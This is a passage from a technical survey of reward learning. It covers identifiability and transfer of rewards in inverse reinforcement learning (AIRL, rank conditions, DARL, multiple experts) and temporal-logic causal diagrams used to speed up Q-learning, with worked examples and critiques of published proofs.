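Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe a different kind of change, which they call *S′-redistribution*. When an action can lead to several next states, one can raise the reward for some and lower it for others, as long as the expected reward of the action stays the same:

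$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R_1(s,a,s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,s')\big]$$

Unlike potential shaping, this condition contains the dynamics $p$, and it may fail as soon as $p$ changes.

Suppose that pressing the button on a coffee machine produces a strong cup or a weak cup, each with probability 1/2. One author doesn't care about strength and assigns both cups a reward of 0. Another prefers strong coffee and assigns +10 to a strong cup and −10 to a weak one. Pressing the button has an expected reward of 0 for both authors. If a soda is worth 5 to each of them, both choose the soda, so their choices can't be used to tell them apart.

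In the target building, the machine produces a strong cup with probability 0.9. Pressing the button is still worth 0 to the first author, but it is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to the second, who should switch to coffee. A program that learned its reward from choices in the source building has no basis for choosing between 0 and 8.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the ambiguity can be as bad as one likes. Take any true reward $R_1$, any source dynamics $p_1$, any target dynamics $p_2$ and any function $\mathcal{L}(s,a)$. Then some reward $R_2$ is an S′-redistribution of $R_1$ under $p_1$ and has an expected value of exactly $\mathcal{L}(s,a)$ under $p_2$, for every state and action whose transition probabilities changed. This is Theorem 4.2 of the paper. Its proof treats each state and action separately and asks for a vector of rewards, one per next state, that solves two equations:

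$$p_1 \cdot R_2 = p_1 \cdot R_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_2 \cdot R_2 = \mathcal{L}(s,a)$$

Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so these equations always have a solution. To make the coffee button worth 100 in the target, we solve $0.5x + 0.5y = 0$ and $0.9x + 0.1y = 100$, which gives rewards of 125 for a strong cup and −125 for a weak one.

The theorem puts no limit on the size of the rewards, which matters when the dynamics change only a little. If the chance of a strong cup rises from 0.5 to 0.51, the rewards would have to be 5,000 and −5,000 to make the second author's button worth 100. If all rewards are known to lie between −10 and 10, the button is worth at most 0.2. But such a bound doesn't help much with transitions that were impossible in the source. S′-redistribution can set their rewards to anything, because they contributed nothing to the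 old expectation. A newly opened door creates such transitions, as did the lava in the inverse reward design experiments.

### Which data leave the ambiguity open

The theorem applies to all data computable from the table of optimal action values, including expert demonstrations. Comparisons are different because when someone judges whether a clip that ends with a strong cup is better than one that ends with a weak cup, the answer depends on the two outcomes, not on their average.

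Skalse and colleagues analyse a common model in which people sometimes make mistakes when comparing clips, but make fewer when the difference in return is large. Under this model, comparisons of clips of any length determine the reward of every possible transition. The reward of a single step can be found by comparing a clip of it with an empty clip, whose return is 0. If $P$ is the probability that people prefer the step, its reward is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $\beta$ measures how reliable they are. With $\beta = 1$, a step that people prefer 73% of the time has a reward of about 1. Answers from perfectly reliable judges would provide less information, because they would give only the order of the clips and not the size of the differences. The result requires people to make mistakes in exactly the assumed way and an unlimited supply of answers. It also does not cover transitions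 that are impossible in the source environment, since no clip from there can show them.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the current state, or on the state and the action, also removes S′-redistribution, so Theorem 4.2 no longer applies. This assumption barely restricts which tasks one can specify, because one can add auxiliary states such as "holding a strong cup" and attach the reward to those. It can be more restrictive when learning from data because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, the recordings may not contain the auxiliary states. If they show only which cell the expert stood in, the assumption amounts to assuming that the expert didn't care about the strength of the coffee.

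### Separating the reward from the shaping

People who use inverse reinforcement learning often hope to optimise the inferred reward in another environment. Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled* with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. Having the same optimal policy in the source environment isn't enough, as the swapped buttons show.

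Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains two components against each other. A *discriminator* receives single steps and estimates whether each came from the expert or from the agent. The agent earns reward for steps that the discriminator attributes to the expert, so it gradually comes to behave like the expert. The discriminator has a prescribed form,

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

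where $\pi$ is the agent's current policy and $g$ and $h$ are learned functions. When training succeeds, the agent's steps look exactly like the expert's, $D$ is 1/2 everywhere, and $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. The method assumes that the expert prefers better actions but keeps some randomness. For such an expert, this logarithm is the *advantage*: how much better an action is than the expert's average prospects in that state.

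The advantage itself would work perfectly as a reward in the source, but it depends on the source's dynamics. With deterministic dynamics and a true reward $r(s)$, the advantage is $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the value of being in $s$. This is the true reward plus a shaping term whose potential is $V$, and $V$ depends on every door and corridor in the source building. If the discriminator stores the advantage as a table of states and actions, the table behaves like the table of buttons above. AIRL uses a separate function $h$ for the shaping and keeps only $g$ for the target. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant in deterministic environments that meet one further condition.

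That condition is *decomposability*, which holds if all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state. If $x$ is linked to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, then $x$ is also linked to $z$.

A chessboard shows why decomposability is needed. Suppose an agent has to move to a neighbouring square at every step and never stops. It alternates between black and white squares whatever it does, so a bonus for standing on black squares would not affect its choices. The demonstrations would therefore fit the inferred reward equally well with or without the bonus. In a target environment where the agent may stand still, the bonus would make it stay on a black square. The chessboard is not decomposable, because its squares are linked only to others of the same colour. It becomes decomposable if the agent sometimes bumps into a wall and stays where it is.

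Fu and colleagues also state the condition for random transitions, where it is too weak. Suppose a lift's buttons are all disconnected, so that it goes to a random floor whatever the passenger presses. Every floor is linked to every other, so the condition holds. But the passenger's choice of button gives no evidence of which floor the passenger likes, so every reward over floors fits the demonstrations. A reward learned in this lift could send the agent to any floor once the buttons work. The proof wrongly concludes that all possible next states must have the same hidden potential. The equations require only that the *expected* potential of the next state be the same for every action. These requirements are equivalent in a deterministic environment, but in the broken lift every potential meets the weaker one.

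### Why the reward has to depend on the state alone

Fu and colleagues conclude that if the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must also depend only on the state. For learned rewards over states and actions, this follows because the possible environments include a building where all buttons do the same thing. A true reward over states makes all the buttons equally good there. The learned reward must do the same, so it cannot be higher for one button than for another.

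Their theorem is too strong where it covers rewards that depend on the next state. Potential shaping depends on the next state but leaves the optimal policies unchanged under all dynamics, so a reward can be disentangled without being a function of the current state alone. Their proof uses an example with rewards for actions, which do fail when the dynamics change. The difference is small in practice because a learning program cannot easily distinguish a shaping term from other functions of the next state, so it is safer to leave the next state out of the reward.

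### The maze and the ant

The 2017 experiments compared rewards over states with rewards over states and actions. In random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward. When the transition probabilities changed, the state-only reward still led to optimal behaviour, while the state-action reward did only slightly better than random choice. In a small maze, the expert had to walk around the left end of a wall, but in the target maze the opening was on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal there. The other learned rewards favoured the old route, which the wall now blocked.

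In the hardest test, the expert was a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards. In the target environment, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled two of its legs, so it had to find a new gait. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) repeated the set-up with a method that adjusts a state-only reward until the agent visits states as often as the expert does. The method needs no separate shaping function.

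| What the disabled ant used | Return | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Policy copied from the healthy ant | −58.8 | Fu and colleagues |
| Reward from an older adversarial method, state-only | −43.4 | Fu and colleagues |
| Reward from AIRL, state-only | 130.3 | Fu and colleagues |
| Reward from f-IRL | 141.1 | Ni and colleagues |
| Reward from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | 145.5 | Ni and colleagues |
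| True reward | 315.5 | Fu and colleagues |

The learned rewards transferred where the copied policy did not, but training on the best of them achieved less than half the return of training on the true reward. The ant learned to crawl forwards on its two hind legs, so the reward clearly captured the goal of moving forwards. It is unclear from the returns how much of the gap comes from errors in the reward and how much from the difficulty of learning with it.

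Later groups had trouble getting AIRL to work at all. Ni and colleagues replaced its learning algorithm with a newer one, soft actor-critic (SAC), and found that AIRL performed poorly on standard tasks even after extensive tuning.

### The rank condition

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend AIRL against such reports and propose a replacement for decomposability. Let $\mathbf{P}$ be the matrix of probabilities with which the expert moves from each state to each other state, let $I$ be the identity matrix and let $|S|$ be the number of states. The condition is

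$$\operatorname{rank}(\mathbf{P} - I) = |S| - 1$$

The rows of $\mathbf{P}$ each sum to 1, so the rank can never be higher. It is lower exactly when the building has two or more separate regions that the expert never leaves after entering. The paper gives an example with three states, in which the middle one leads to each of the three with probability 1/3 and the outer two are traps:

$$\mathbf{P} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

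All three states are linked, so decomposability holds, but the rank is 1 instead of 2.

The condition applies only in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because the derivation's matrix $\gamma\mathbf{P} - I$ has full rank for any smaller $\gamma$. More seriously, the broken lift satisfies the condition. With three floors and a probability of 1/3 for each, $\mathbf{P} - I$ has rank 2, as required, but the demonstrations still provide no information about the floors. The derivation misses this case because it averages over the expert's actions, while the reward can be inferred only from the differences between actions. It then solves for the hidden potential by assuming that the learned and true rewards are equal, which is what it set out to prove. A sound test for state-only rewards would check whether any non-constant potential has the same expected next value under every action.

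Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the rank condition almost always holds in large environments. They draw each row of $\mathbf{P}$ at random, with no state favoured over any other, and prove that $\mathbf{P} - I$ then has one singular value of 0 and all others close to 1. Because the others are far from 0, the condition holds by a wide margin. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with the proof. But such a matrix lets the agent jump from any state to almost any other, whereas in a real building it can reach only neighbouring cells. For an agent that moves left and right at random along a corridor of 100 cells, the second-smallest singular value is about 0.0005, so the condition holds only by a narrow margin. Zhang and colleagues extend the proof to a limited number of obstacles and observe in their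 maze simulations that wider barriers push the singular values further from 1.

The practical advice in the two papers has better support than the theory. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that uses only data from the agent's current policy, and then training the new policy in the target with SAC, which reuses old data and explores more. On three maze transfers and two ant transfers, this combination came close to training on the true reward, while rewards learned with SAC transferred badly. The earlier paper attributes the difference to SAC's bonus for random behaviour getting mixed into the learned reward, and the later one to the extra variance from reusing old data. Neither explanation accounts for the poor results of Ni and colleagues, whose version of AIRL with SAC failed to imitate the expert even in the source. In the earlier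 paper, AIRL with SAC came close to the expert's level there, with several policy updates after each discriminator update.

### Hiding the dynamics from the learned reward

A state-only reward cannot penalise an action in itself. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) try to remove the dynamics from the reward while keeping actions in it. They observe that a discriminator can build a shaping term into a reward table over states and actions only if it can predict the next state. Their method, DARL, therefore passes the state and action through separate encoders, penalises the encoders for retaining information about the next state, and gives the discriminator the resulting encodings.

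DARL also addresses a problem unrelated to the dynamics. The discriminator trains against the current agent, so it loses its ability to recognise bad behaviour as the agent improves. In a test on a simulated running robot, the final discriminator gave higher rewards to poor runs than to good ones. This reward would mislead a new agent trained from scratch in the target environment, because its first runs would be poor. DARL therefore saves a copy of the discriminator every five rounds and averages the rewards from all the copies.

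Luo and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, drawing gravity at random from 20 values between roughly half and twice its strength on Earth. They measured *reward consistency*, the share of training updates for which the learned and true rewards agree on whether the agent got better or worse. DARL scored between 0.91 and 0.94 on the four robots. AIRL scored between 0.29 and 0.61 with state-only rewards and between 0.24 and 0.53 with actions included, often no better than chance. Agents trained on DARL's reward did about as well as agents trained on the true one.

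The strength of the penalty needs careful tuning. Without the penalty, the reward worked in the original environment, but the agent learned nothing from it in the changed one. When the penalty was too strong, the encoders also discarded information that the reward needed. Changing gravity is also a mild test of transfer between causal structures, because the robot's legs respond differently but the same actions still cause the same kinds of events. The experiments do not show how DARL would perform if an action no longer had its usual effect, as when a door is locked.

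### Experts in several buildings

One can gather more varied demonstrations instead of restricting the reward. In the example with the hall and two rooms, the table that gave a reward of 1 for pressing button a explained the expert's behaviour perfectly. If the demonstrations also show the expert pressing b after the wires are swapped, the table no longer explains them all, but the true reward does.

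With rewards over states and actions, this becomes a question about subspaces. An expert in an environment with dynamics $P$ reveals the reward up to terms of the form

$$\gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

These terms form a subspace $U_P$ that depends on $P$. A second expert with the same reward in an environment $P'$ narrows the ambiguity to the terms in both $U_P$ and $U_{P'}$. Constants are always in both and are harmless. If they are the only such terms, the two experts together determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express this condition as a requirement that a matrix built from both transition laws have rank $2|S| - 1$. They extend it to more than two experts and to rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They also give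 a weaker condition under which every reward that fits both experts leads to an optimal policy in a given third environment.

One of their results is that experts cannot reveal the reward completely if some variables are *exogenous*, meaning that they affect the agent but the agent cannot influence them. For example, an expert who dislikes street noise but can't reduce it in any of the buildings where we observe them behaves like one who doesn't mind it. The missing part of the reward doesn't matter as long as the agent has no control over the noise, but it does matter if the target environment has windows that the agent can close. Earlier demonstrations are least useful when the causal structure changes so that the agent gains influence over a variable.

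### Nearly identical buildings

A rank condition either holds or fails, and knowing that it holds is of little use with a finite number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define a weaker goal. A learned reward is *ε-transferable* to a set of transition laws if, under each of them, its optimal policy loses at most ε compared with the best policy for the true reward.

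They show with a two-state, two-action example that the rank condition doesn't guarantee this. The expert earns 1 for each step in state 1. In one source environment the actions have no effect, as in the broken lift. In the other, one action in state 0 raises the chance of staying there by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But a learner who gets the sign of the reward wrong, and concludes that the expert dislikes state 1, still explains the expert's behavior perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second, with an error that shrinks along with β. In a third environment, where actions determine where the agent goes, using the reversed reward lowers the agent's return by about 4.81.

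Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank with *principal angles*, which measure how much the directions of two subspaces differ. To see why the angle matters, suppose a point is known to lie within a millimetre of each of two straight lines on a sheet of paper. The point is at most 1.4 millimetres from the crossing if the lines meet at a right angle, but it can be 115 millimetres away if they meet at one degree. Similarly, a reward that explains two experts with only small errors can itself be far from the true reward if the subspaces $U_P$ and $U_{P'}$ are nearly parallel.

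From this they derive two guarantees. If at least two experts act under sufficiently different transition laws, and the learned reward explains all the experts well enough, the reward is ε-transferable to any transition law. With a single expert, a similar guarantee covers small changes to the source. They also give an algorithm that, with high probability, finds a reward under which all $K$ experts are close to optimal. The number of steps it takes grows with $K^2$ and with the inverse square of the permitted error. The reward in these results may depend on actions but not on the next state, so the strength of the coffee must be part of the state.

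### Choosing where to watch the expert

If the differences between environments matter so much, it makes sense to choose them deliberately. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that has a fixed set of environments and chooses in each round which one the expert should demonstrate the task in. This suits a robotics laboratory, where changing an object's weight or friction is easier than getting more of a skilled operator's time.

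The algorithm scores how informative an environment is by how much the expert's best behaviour there would change if the reward changed. The broken lift scores zero for every change in the value of a floor, so no number of demonstrations in it would help. At the start, the learner has too little information about the reward to estimate these scores, so it visits all environments in turn. Once its estimate of the reward is reliable enough, it always picks the environment that would add the most information about aspects of the reward that are still uncertain.

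After $n$ rounds, the worst loss across the available environments is of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, and this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. For an environment outside the set, the loss shrinks at the same rate, but a fixed error can remain if success there depends on parts of the reward that can't be learned from the available environments. In experiments, the method matched the transfer performance of competing methods with up to five times fewer demonstrations.

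The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how random the expert's choices are. Villin and colleagues show that an imperfect expert adds an error proportional to the imperfection. The assumption about features is harder to relax. If there is no feature for flower pots, no choice of environments will reveal what the expert thinks of them.

### When it matters how the agent arrived

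State-only rewards are the simplest defence against new dynamics, but they don't suit many tasks. Suppose an agent can reach an upstairs office in one step by goods lift or in two by escalator. Arriving earns 1 and ends the task, but each lift ride incurs a penalty of 0.5 because the lift is noisy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted return is 0.5 for the lift and 0.9 for the escalator, so the expert takes the escalator.

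A learner that can only reward being in a place cannot represent the objection to the lift, because both routes end on the same landing. If only the landing has a reward, the lift is worth 1 and the escalator 0.9, so the lift looks better. The learner can still explain the expert's choice by assigning a reward of more than 0.1 to being on the escalator. If it chooses 0.2, the escalator is worth 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, which fits every demonstration.

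In the target environment, ordinary stairs replace the escalator, and the agent can stop on them. Under the learned reward, standing there forever earns 0.2 per step, for a discounted total of 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, which is more than the 1.1 for going on to the office. The agent therefore never reaches the office, whereas under the true reward it would have walked up. The learned reward is state-only, as the theory recommends, but the theory's guarantee does not apply because the true reward is not state-only.

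The remedy is to add the missing information to the state, in this case one bit that records whether the agent came by lift. The reward is then 0.5 on the landing with the bit set, 1 on the landing without it, and 0 on the stairs. This reward again depends only on the state, and it works in both buildings, provided the learner can observe the bit in the demonstrations.

Reward machines supply such memory, but not always enough. In the coffee-or-soda machine of Corazza and colleagues, good and bad coffee both lead to the terminal state $q_4$, with rewards of 1 and 0.1 on the transitions into it. A reward that depends only on the cell and the machine state is the same for both deliveries once the machine is in $q_4$, so each reward needs its own delivery state.

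Adding memory also changes what "the dynamics" means, because the agent now moves through pairs of a cell and a machine state, and the machine's update rules partly determine how those pairs change. If the target's coffee machine beeps after cleaning and the beep sets the "has coffee" bit, the agent can receive reward for an empty cup even when the reward over pairs is perfectly disentangled from doors, floors and lifts. No guarantee about the numerical rewards covers this error, because a wrongly set bit is mathematically just another transition.

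## Writing down which events can follow which

A numerical reward contains no information about which doors open both ways or where the keys are. An agent can discover these facts by trial and error, or someone who knows the building can write them down. The temporal-logic-based causal diagram (TL-CD) of Paliwal and colleagues is a notation for writing down such facts about the environment without changing the task.

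### Nodes, edges and timing

A TL-CD is a directed graph without cycles. Its nodes are LTLf formulas, and an edge from ψ to φ means that ψ is a cause and φ its effect. Each edge translates into the formula G(ψ → φ), "whenever ψ holds, φ holds too". The whole diagram translates into the conjunction of these formulas:

$$\varphi^{\mathcal C} = \bigwedge_{(\psi,\,\varphi)\,\in\,\text{edges}} \mathbf{G}(\psi \rightarrow \varphi)$$

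The effect can be that something happens at once, later or never. The formula F ψ ("eventually ψ") is short for "true U ψ" and means that ψ holds now or at some later step. The edge from "button" to "F light" means that pressing the button eventually turns on the light. The edge from "key" to "G ¬exit" means that an agent who picks up the key never reaches the exit from then on. The edges allow no exceptions, so a TL-CD cannot express that a coffee machine makes good coffee nine times out of ten.

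Paliwal and colleagues also require that the cause be settled no later than the effect. For each formula they compute the earliest and latest steps at which it can turn out true, and the same for false, counting from the current step. All four numbers are 0 for a single event, and X ("next") adds 1 to each. "Always ψ" can turn out false as early as ψ can, but no finite number of steps can confirm it, so its other times are infinite. An edge is allowed if neither of the cause's latest times is later than either of the effect's earliest times.

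The edge from "plant" to "X tree" passes because 0 is less than 1. The edge from "X plant" to "tree" fails because the cause may not be settled until step 1, while the effect can be settled at step 0. Ties pass, so a cause and its effect may happen at the same step. A cause containing "eventually" or "until" has an infinite latest time, which rules it out for almost every effect. In practice, a cause can refer only to a fixed number of steps ahead.

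### The farmer's seed as an automaton

The standard example is a farmer who has one seed and wants a tree. The farmer can plant the seed and wait for it to grow, or sell it and use the money to buy a tree. However, nobody ever offers a tree for less than the price of a seed. The diagram has two edges, which give the formula

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{plant} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\text{tree}) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}(\text{sell} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathbf{X}\,\text{buy})$$

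The second part means that after a sale, no later step contains a purchase.

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton, which reads a label sequence and ends in an accepting state exactly when the sequence satisfies the formula. For a TL-CD, this is the *causal automaton*. The one for the seed needs five states:

| State | What has happened so far | Accepting? | Labels that lead to the dead state |
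|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No sale, and no tree due | Yes | None |
| Planted | Planting at the last step, so a tree is due now | No | Any without "tree" |
| Sold | A sale, and no tree due | Yes | Any with "buy" |
| Sold and planted | A sale, and a tree is due now | No | Any with "buy" or without "tree" |
| Dead | A broken rule | No | All (the automaton never leaves) |

On the sequence {plant}, {tree}, the automaton moves to "planted" and back to "start", so it accepts. On {sell}, ∅, {buy}, it moves to "sold", stays there for one step and then enters the dead state, after which no continuation can make it accept.

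The automaton tracks only what the rules depend on, which here is whether a sale has happened and whether a tree is due, so it stays small for simple diagrams. In the worst case, however, the size of the automaton for an LTLf formula is doubly exponential in the formula's length.

### When a diagram holds

Corazza and colleagues say that a TL-CD *holds* for an environment if every label sequence the environment can produce satisfies it. A diagram that holds may also allow sequences that the environment cannot produce. An empty diagram holds for every environment but is useless because it rules out no sequences. Adding rules makes a diagram more informative, but each new rule could be wrong.

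A diagram can easily allow sequences that cannot happen, as the coffee-or-soda building shows. Under the rule from the first section, an agent with soda does not reach the office before it touches the flower pot. That rule alone allows the sequence {soda}, {pot}, {office}, although the pot traps the agent in the real building. Corazza and colleagues therefore include a second rule in their diagram, that the agent never reaches the office after touching the pot. Each rule is true on its own, but both are needed to show that the agent cannot deliver soda.

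The seed diagram does not hold in this sense. A farmer who can produce {plant}, {tree} can also produce the one-step sequence {plant}, because every beginning of an attainable sequence is attainable. That short sequence has no next step, so it breaks the rule about planting. The same problem affects every rule that requires a later event.

Paliwal and colleagues use a looser condition they call *compatibility*. Whatever the agent has done so far, some continuation in the environment must lead the causal automaton to an accepting state. The seed diagram is compatible with a world in which every planted seed grows, because {plant} can continue with {tree}. If some seeds died, the automaton could enter the dead state, so the diagram would not be compatible.

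### Outcomes that are settled early

Paliwal and colleagues describe the task with a second automaton, which accepts label sequences that should receive a reward of 1. The agent runs both automata side by side, and the pair of their current states is called a *configuration*. A configuration is *causally accepting* if every continuation that satisfies the diagram completes the task and *causally rejecting* if none does, but many configurations are neither.

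At the start, the farmer's configuration is neither causally accepting nor causally rejecting, because the outcome depends on what the farmer does. Planting makes it causally accepting, since any continuation that satisfies the diagram has a tree at the next step. Selling makes it causally rejecting, since the task automaton can now accept only after a purchase, which the diagram forbids. Either action settles the outcome before the farmer has a tree or has spent years looking for one.

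To classify a configuration, a breadth-first search visits every configuration reachable from it, keeps those in which the causal automaton accepts, and checks whether the task automaton accepts in all, some or none of them. With $n$ events, $|T|$ states in the task automaton and $|C|$ states in the causal automaton, the search takes at most on the order of $2^n \cdot |T| \cdot |C|$ steps, which is 16 × 4 × 5 = 320 for the seed. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states in the environment, so it is the same for a small field and a large farm. It does grow exponentially with the number of events, and 20 events already give more than a million labels. Searching backwards from the configurations in which the causal automaton accepts avoids repeating the search for every configuration.

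The learning algorithm, Q-learning with TL-CD (QTLCD), adds this classification to QRM. Before training, it finds all the causally accepting and rejecting configurations. During an episode, it updates both automata after each action. If the new configuration is causally accepting, the agent immediately receives the reward of 1 that it would have earned later, and if it is causally rejecting, the agent receives 0. In both cases the algorithm updates the value of the last action and ends the episode, because the outcome is already certain.

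### Three experiments

Paliwal and colleagues compared QTLCD with QRM in three simulated environments. Both algorithms had the same task automaton, but only QTLCD had the diagram. The published curves show the average of 10 independent runs.

| Environment | Task | Rules in the diagram | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small office, 17 × 9 grid | Open door a, take key 1 and leave by exit 1, or open door b, take key 2 and leave by exit 2 | After taking key 2, the agent never leaves by exit 2 | About 1.5 times faster |
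| Large office, 25 × 25 grid | Collect both keys, then leave by either exit | After taking key 2, the agent can never get key 1 | About 3 times faster |
| Crossroad | Cross the road when the light is on | After the agent presses the button, the light eventually turns on; the agent crosses exactly when the light is on | Faster on average, with no factor given |

In both offices, the diagram helps because one-way doors create dead ends. A QRM agent that takes the wrong key keeps wandering until the episode ends, while a QTLCD agent stops at once and starts again. The large office was meant to show the effect of more causally rejecting states, but it also has a different map, a larger grid and a harder task, so the difference between 1.5 and 3 may have several causes. The speed-up in any building depends on how much time an uninformed agent would waste there.

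The crossroad tests early success instead of early failure. After the agent presses the button, the light has a 1% chance of turning on at each step, so the average wait is 100 steps. QTLCD skips the wait because pressing the button leads to a causally accepting configuration. This requires the second rule, which describes the agent's behaviour rather than the road. Paliwal and colleagues assume that the agent already crosses when the light is on and can only wait when it is off. The agent therefore only has to learn to reach the button and press it.

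### Deadlines and discounting

The classification assumes that episodes can go on forever and that a late reward is worth as much as an early one. Paliwal and colleagues note that its predicted reward may differ from the one the agent would get if the episode timed out.

If an agent at the crossroad has $m$ steps left, the light turns on in time with probability $1 - 0.99^m$. This is 63% with 100 steps left and less than 10% with 10 steps left, and the agent needs about 230 steps for a 90% chance. QTLCD gives a reward of 1 for pressing the button in all these cases. Suppose a footbridge also always gets the agent across in 30 steps. An agent with 100 steps left should take the bridge, but QTLCD assigns both options an undiscounted value of 1.

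Discounting causes a similar error even without a deadline. If the light turns on after $N$ steps, a reward at that moment is worth $\gamma^N$ when the agent presses the button. With a discount factor of 0.99, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^N] = \frac{0.01\,\gamma}{1 - 0.99\,\gamma} \approx 0.50$$

The footbridge is worth $0.99^{30}$, or about 0.74, so the agent should take it. QTLCD gives a reward of 1 as soon as the agent presses the button, which makes the button look better. The agent then learns the wrong policy even though the diagram is correct.

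One could fix this for the farmer by giving a reward of $\gamma$ instead of 1, because the tree always takes exactly one step to grow. The right reward for the light depends on the 1% chance per step, but "eventually" doesn't specify how long something takes.

Neither error affects early failures. If no continuation earns a reward, none earns one before the deadline, and a discounted reward of 0 is still 0. The two office experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the method than the crossroad experiment.

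### A promise that the agent has to keep

Paliwal and colleagues write that QTLCD inherits the optimality of QRM, but Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2025) later wrote in *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* that the method "lacks rigorous theoretical guarantees". They give no example of a failure, though one is easy to construct, even without deadlines or discounting.

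One example is the task of bringing coffee to the office in a building with no traps, where the agent can reach the office from every cell. The rule G(coffee → F office) is compatible with this building because an agent with coffee can always continue to the office. Picking up coffee is therefore causally accepting, so QTLCD gives the full reward and ends the episode at the coffee machine. In the published pseudocode, each step updates only the table for the current state of the task, so the table for carrying coffee is never updated and the agent never learns the way to the office.

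The rule is compatible because the agent *can* reach the office, but the algorithm treats the rule as a guarantee that the agent *will* reach it. This causes no error at the crossroad because the agent has only one valid action after pressing the button.

The stricter definition, under which every attainable sequence must satisfy the diagram, excludes the coffee rule and every early success. If a diagram holds in this sense, the labels so far always satisfy it, so the diagram allows the sequence to stop immediately. A configuration is causally accepting only if every allowed continuation earns the reward, including this one, so the agent must already have completed the task. For example, replacing "next" with the weak next, which requires a tree only if there is another step, makes the seed diagram hold. But the sequence may then end right after planting, so planting is no longer causally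 accepting.

Early failures are still possible under the strict definition, because a diagram that holds can rule out every rewarded continuation. The 2024 method of Corazza and colleagues combines the causal automaton with the reward machine. It requires the strict definition, is proven to converge, and stops exploration early only where no further reward or penalty is possible.

### What happens when a rule is false

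Suppose the one-way door in the small office is replaced with an ordinary one, so that an agent with key 2 can now leave by exit 2. QTLCD with the old diagram still ends the episode with a reward of 0 when the agent takes key 2. The agent therefore never reaches exit 2 and never discovers that the rule is wrong. A QRM agent without a diagram would eventually find the new route.

Even if the agent breaks a rule, QTLCD does not report it. The violation puts the causal automaton in its dead state, from which no continuation satisfies the diagram. Any statement about all satisfying continuations is then vacuously true, so the configuration counts as both causally accepting and causally rejecting. The pseudocode checks for rejection last, so the agent receives a reward of 0 even if it has just completed the task.

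Runtime verification, which checks a running system against a specification, handles this better. Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, study monitors that use assumptions about a system to reach verdicts early. In one example, the system must produce an event *a* within the first 10 units of time and no event *b* within the first 20. Without assumptions, the monitor cannot confirm this until after time 20. If it can assume that no *b* comes within 10 units after an *a*, it can confirm the property at time 10, provided it sees an *a* then and has seen no *b* so far.

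Their monitor has four possible outputs: satisfied, violated, unknown and *out-of-model*. It outputs *out-of-model* when the observations contradict the assumptions, so the user knows to revise the assumptions. Cimatti and colleagues also state assumptions about infinite runs instead of finite ones, which would also resolve the difficulty with early success. Every infinite run in the farmer's world satisfies the rule about planting, but a run in which the agent walks in circles forever does not satisfy the rule about coffee.

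Adding an out-of-model output to QTLCD would reveal a false rule only if the agent got far enough to break it. The agent would also have to continue some episodes after the outcome seems settled. This would lose part of the speed-up but give the agent a chance to notice that the environment has changed.

### Whether these diagrams are causal

In the small office, the diagram has an edge from taking key 2 to never leaving by exit 2. The one-way door traps the agent, and the key only happens to lie behind it. An agent could take the key and leave by exit 2 if somebody moved the key into the corridor, and an agent that went through the door would still be trapped if somebody removed the key. The edge correctly describes which events can follow which, but predictions based on it would be wrong if somebody rearranged the building in these ways.

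The formula doesn't determine the direction of an edge either. "If the agent takes key 2, it never leaves by exit 2" is logically equivalent to "if the agent is going to leave by exit 2, it isn't taking key 2 now". Only the timing rule excludes the second version. When both events happen at the same step, the timing rule allows both directions. At the crossroad, for example, it accepts both "if the light is on, the agent crosses" and "if the agent isn't crossing, the light is off" as edges, even though not crossing doesn't cause the light to be off.

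The name "causal automaton" fits one philosophical tradition. Regularity theories hold, roughly, that a cause is something that its effect invariably follows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation*, these theories fell out of use as counterfactual theories rose. It describes inferential theories as their possible successors. These say that one can infer an effect from its cause given a suitable background theory. A causal automaton supports this kind of inference. For example, from a sale and the farmer's rules, one can infer that there will be no purchase.

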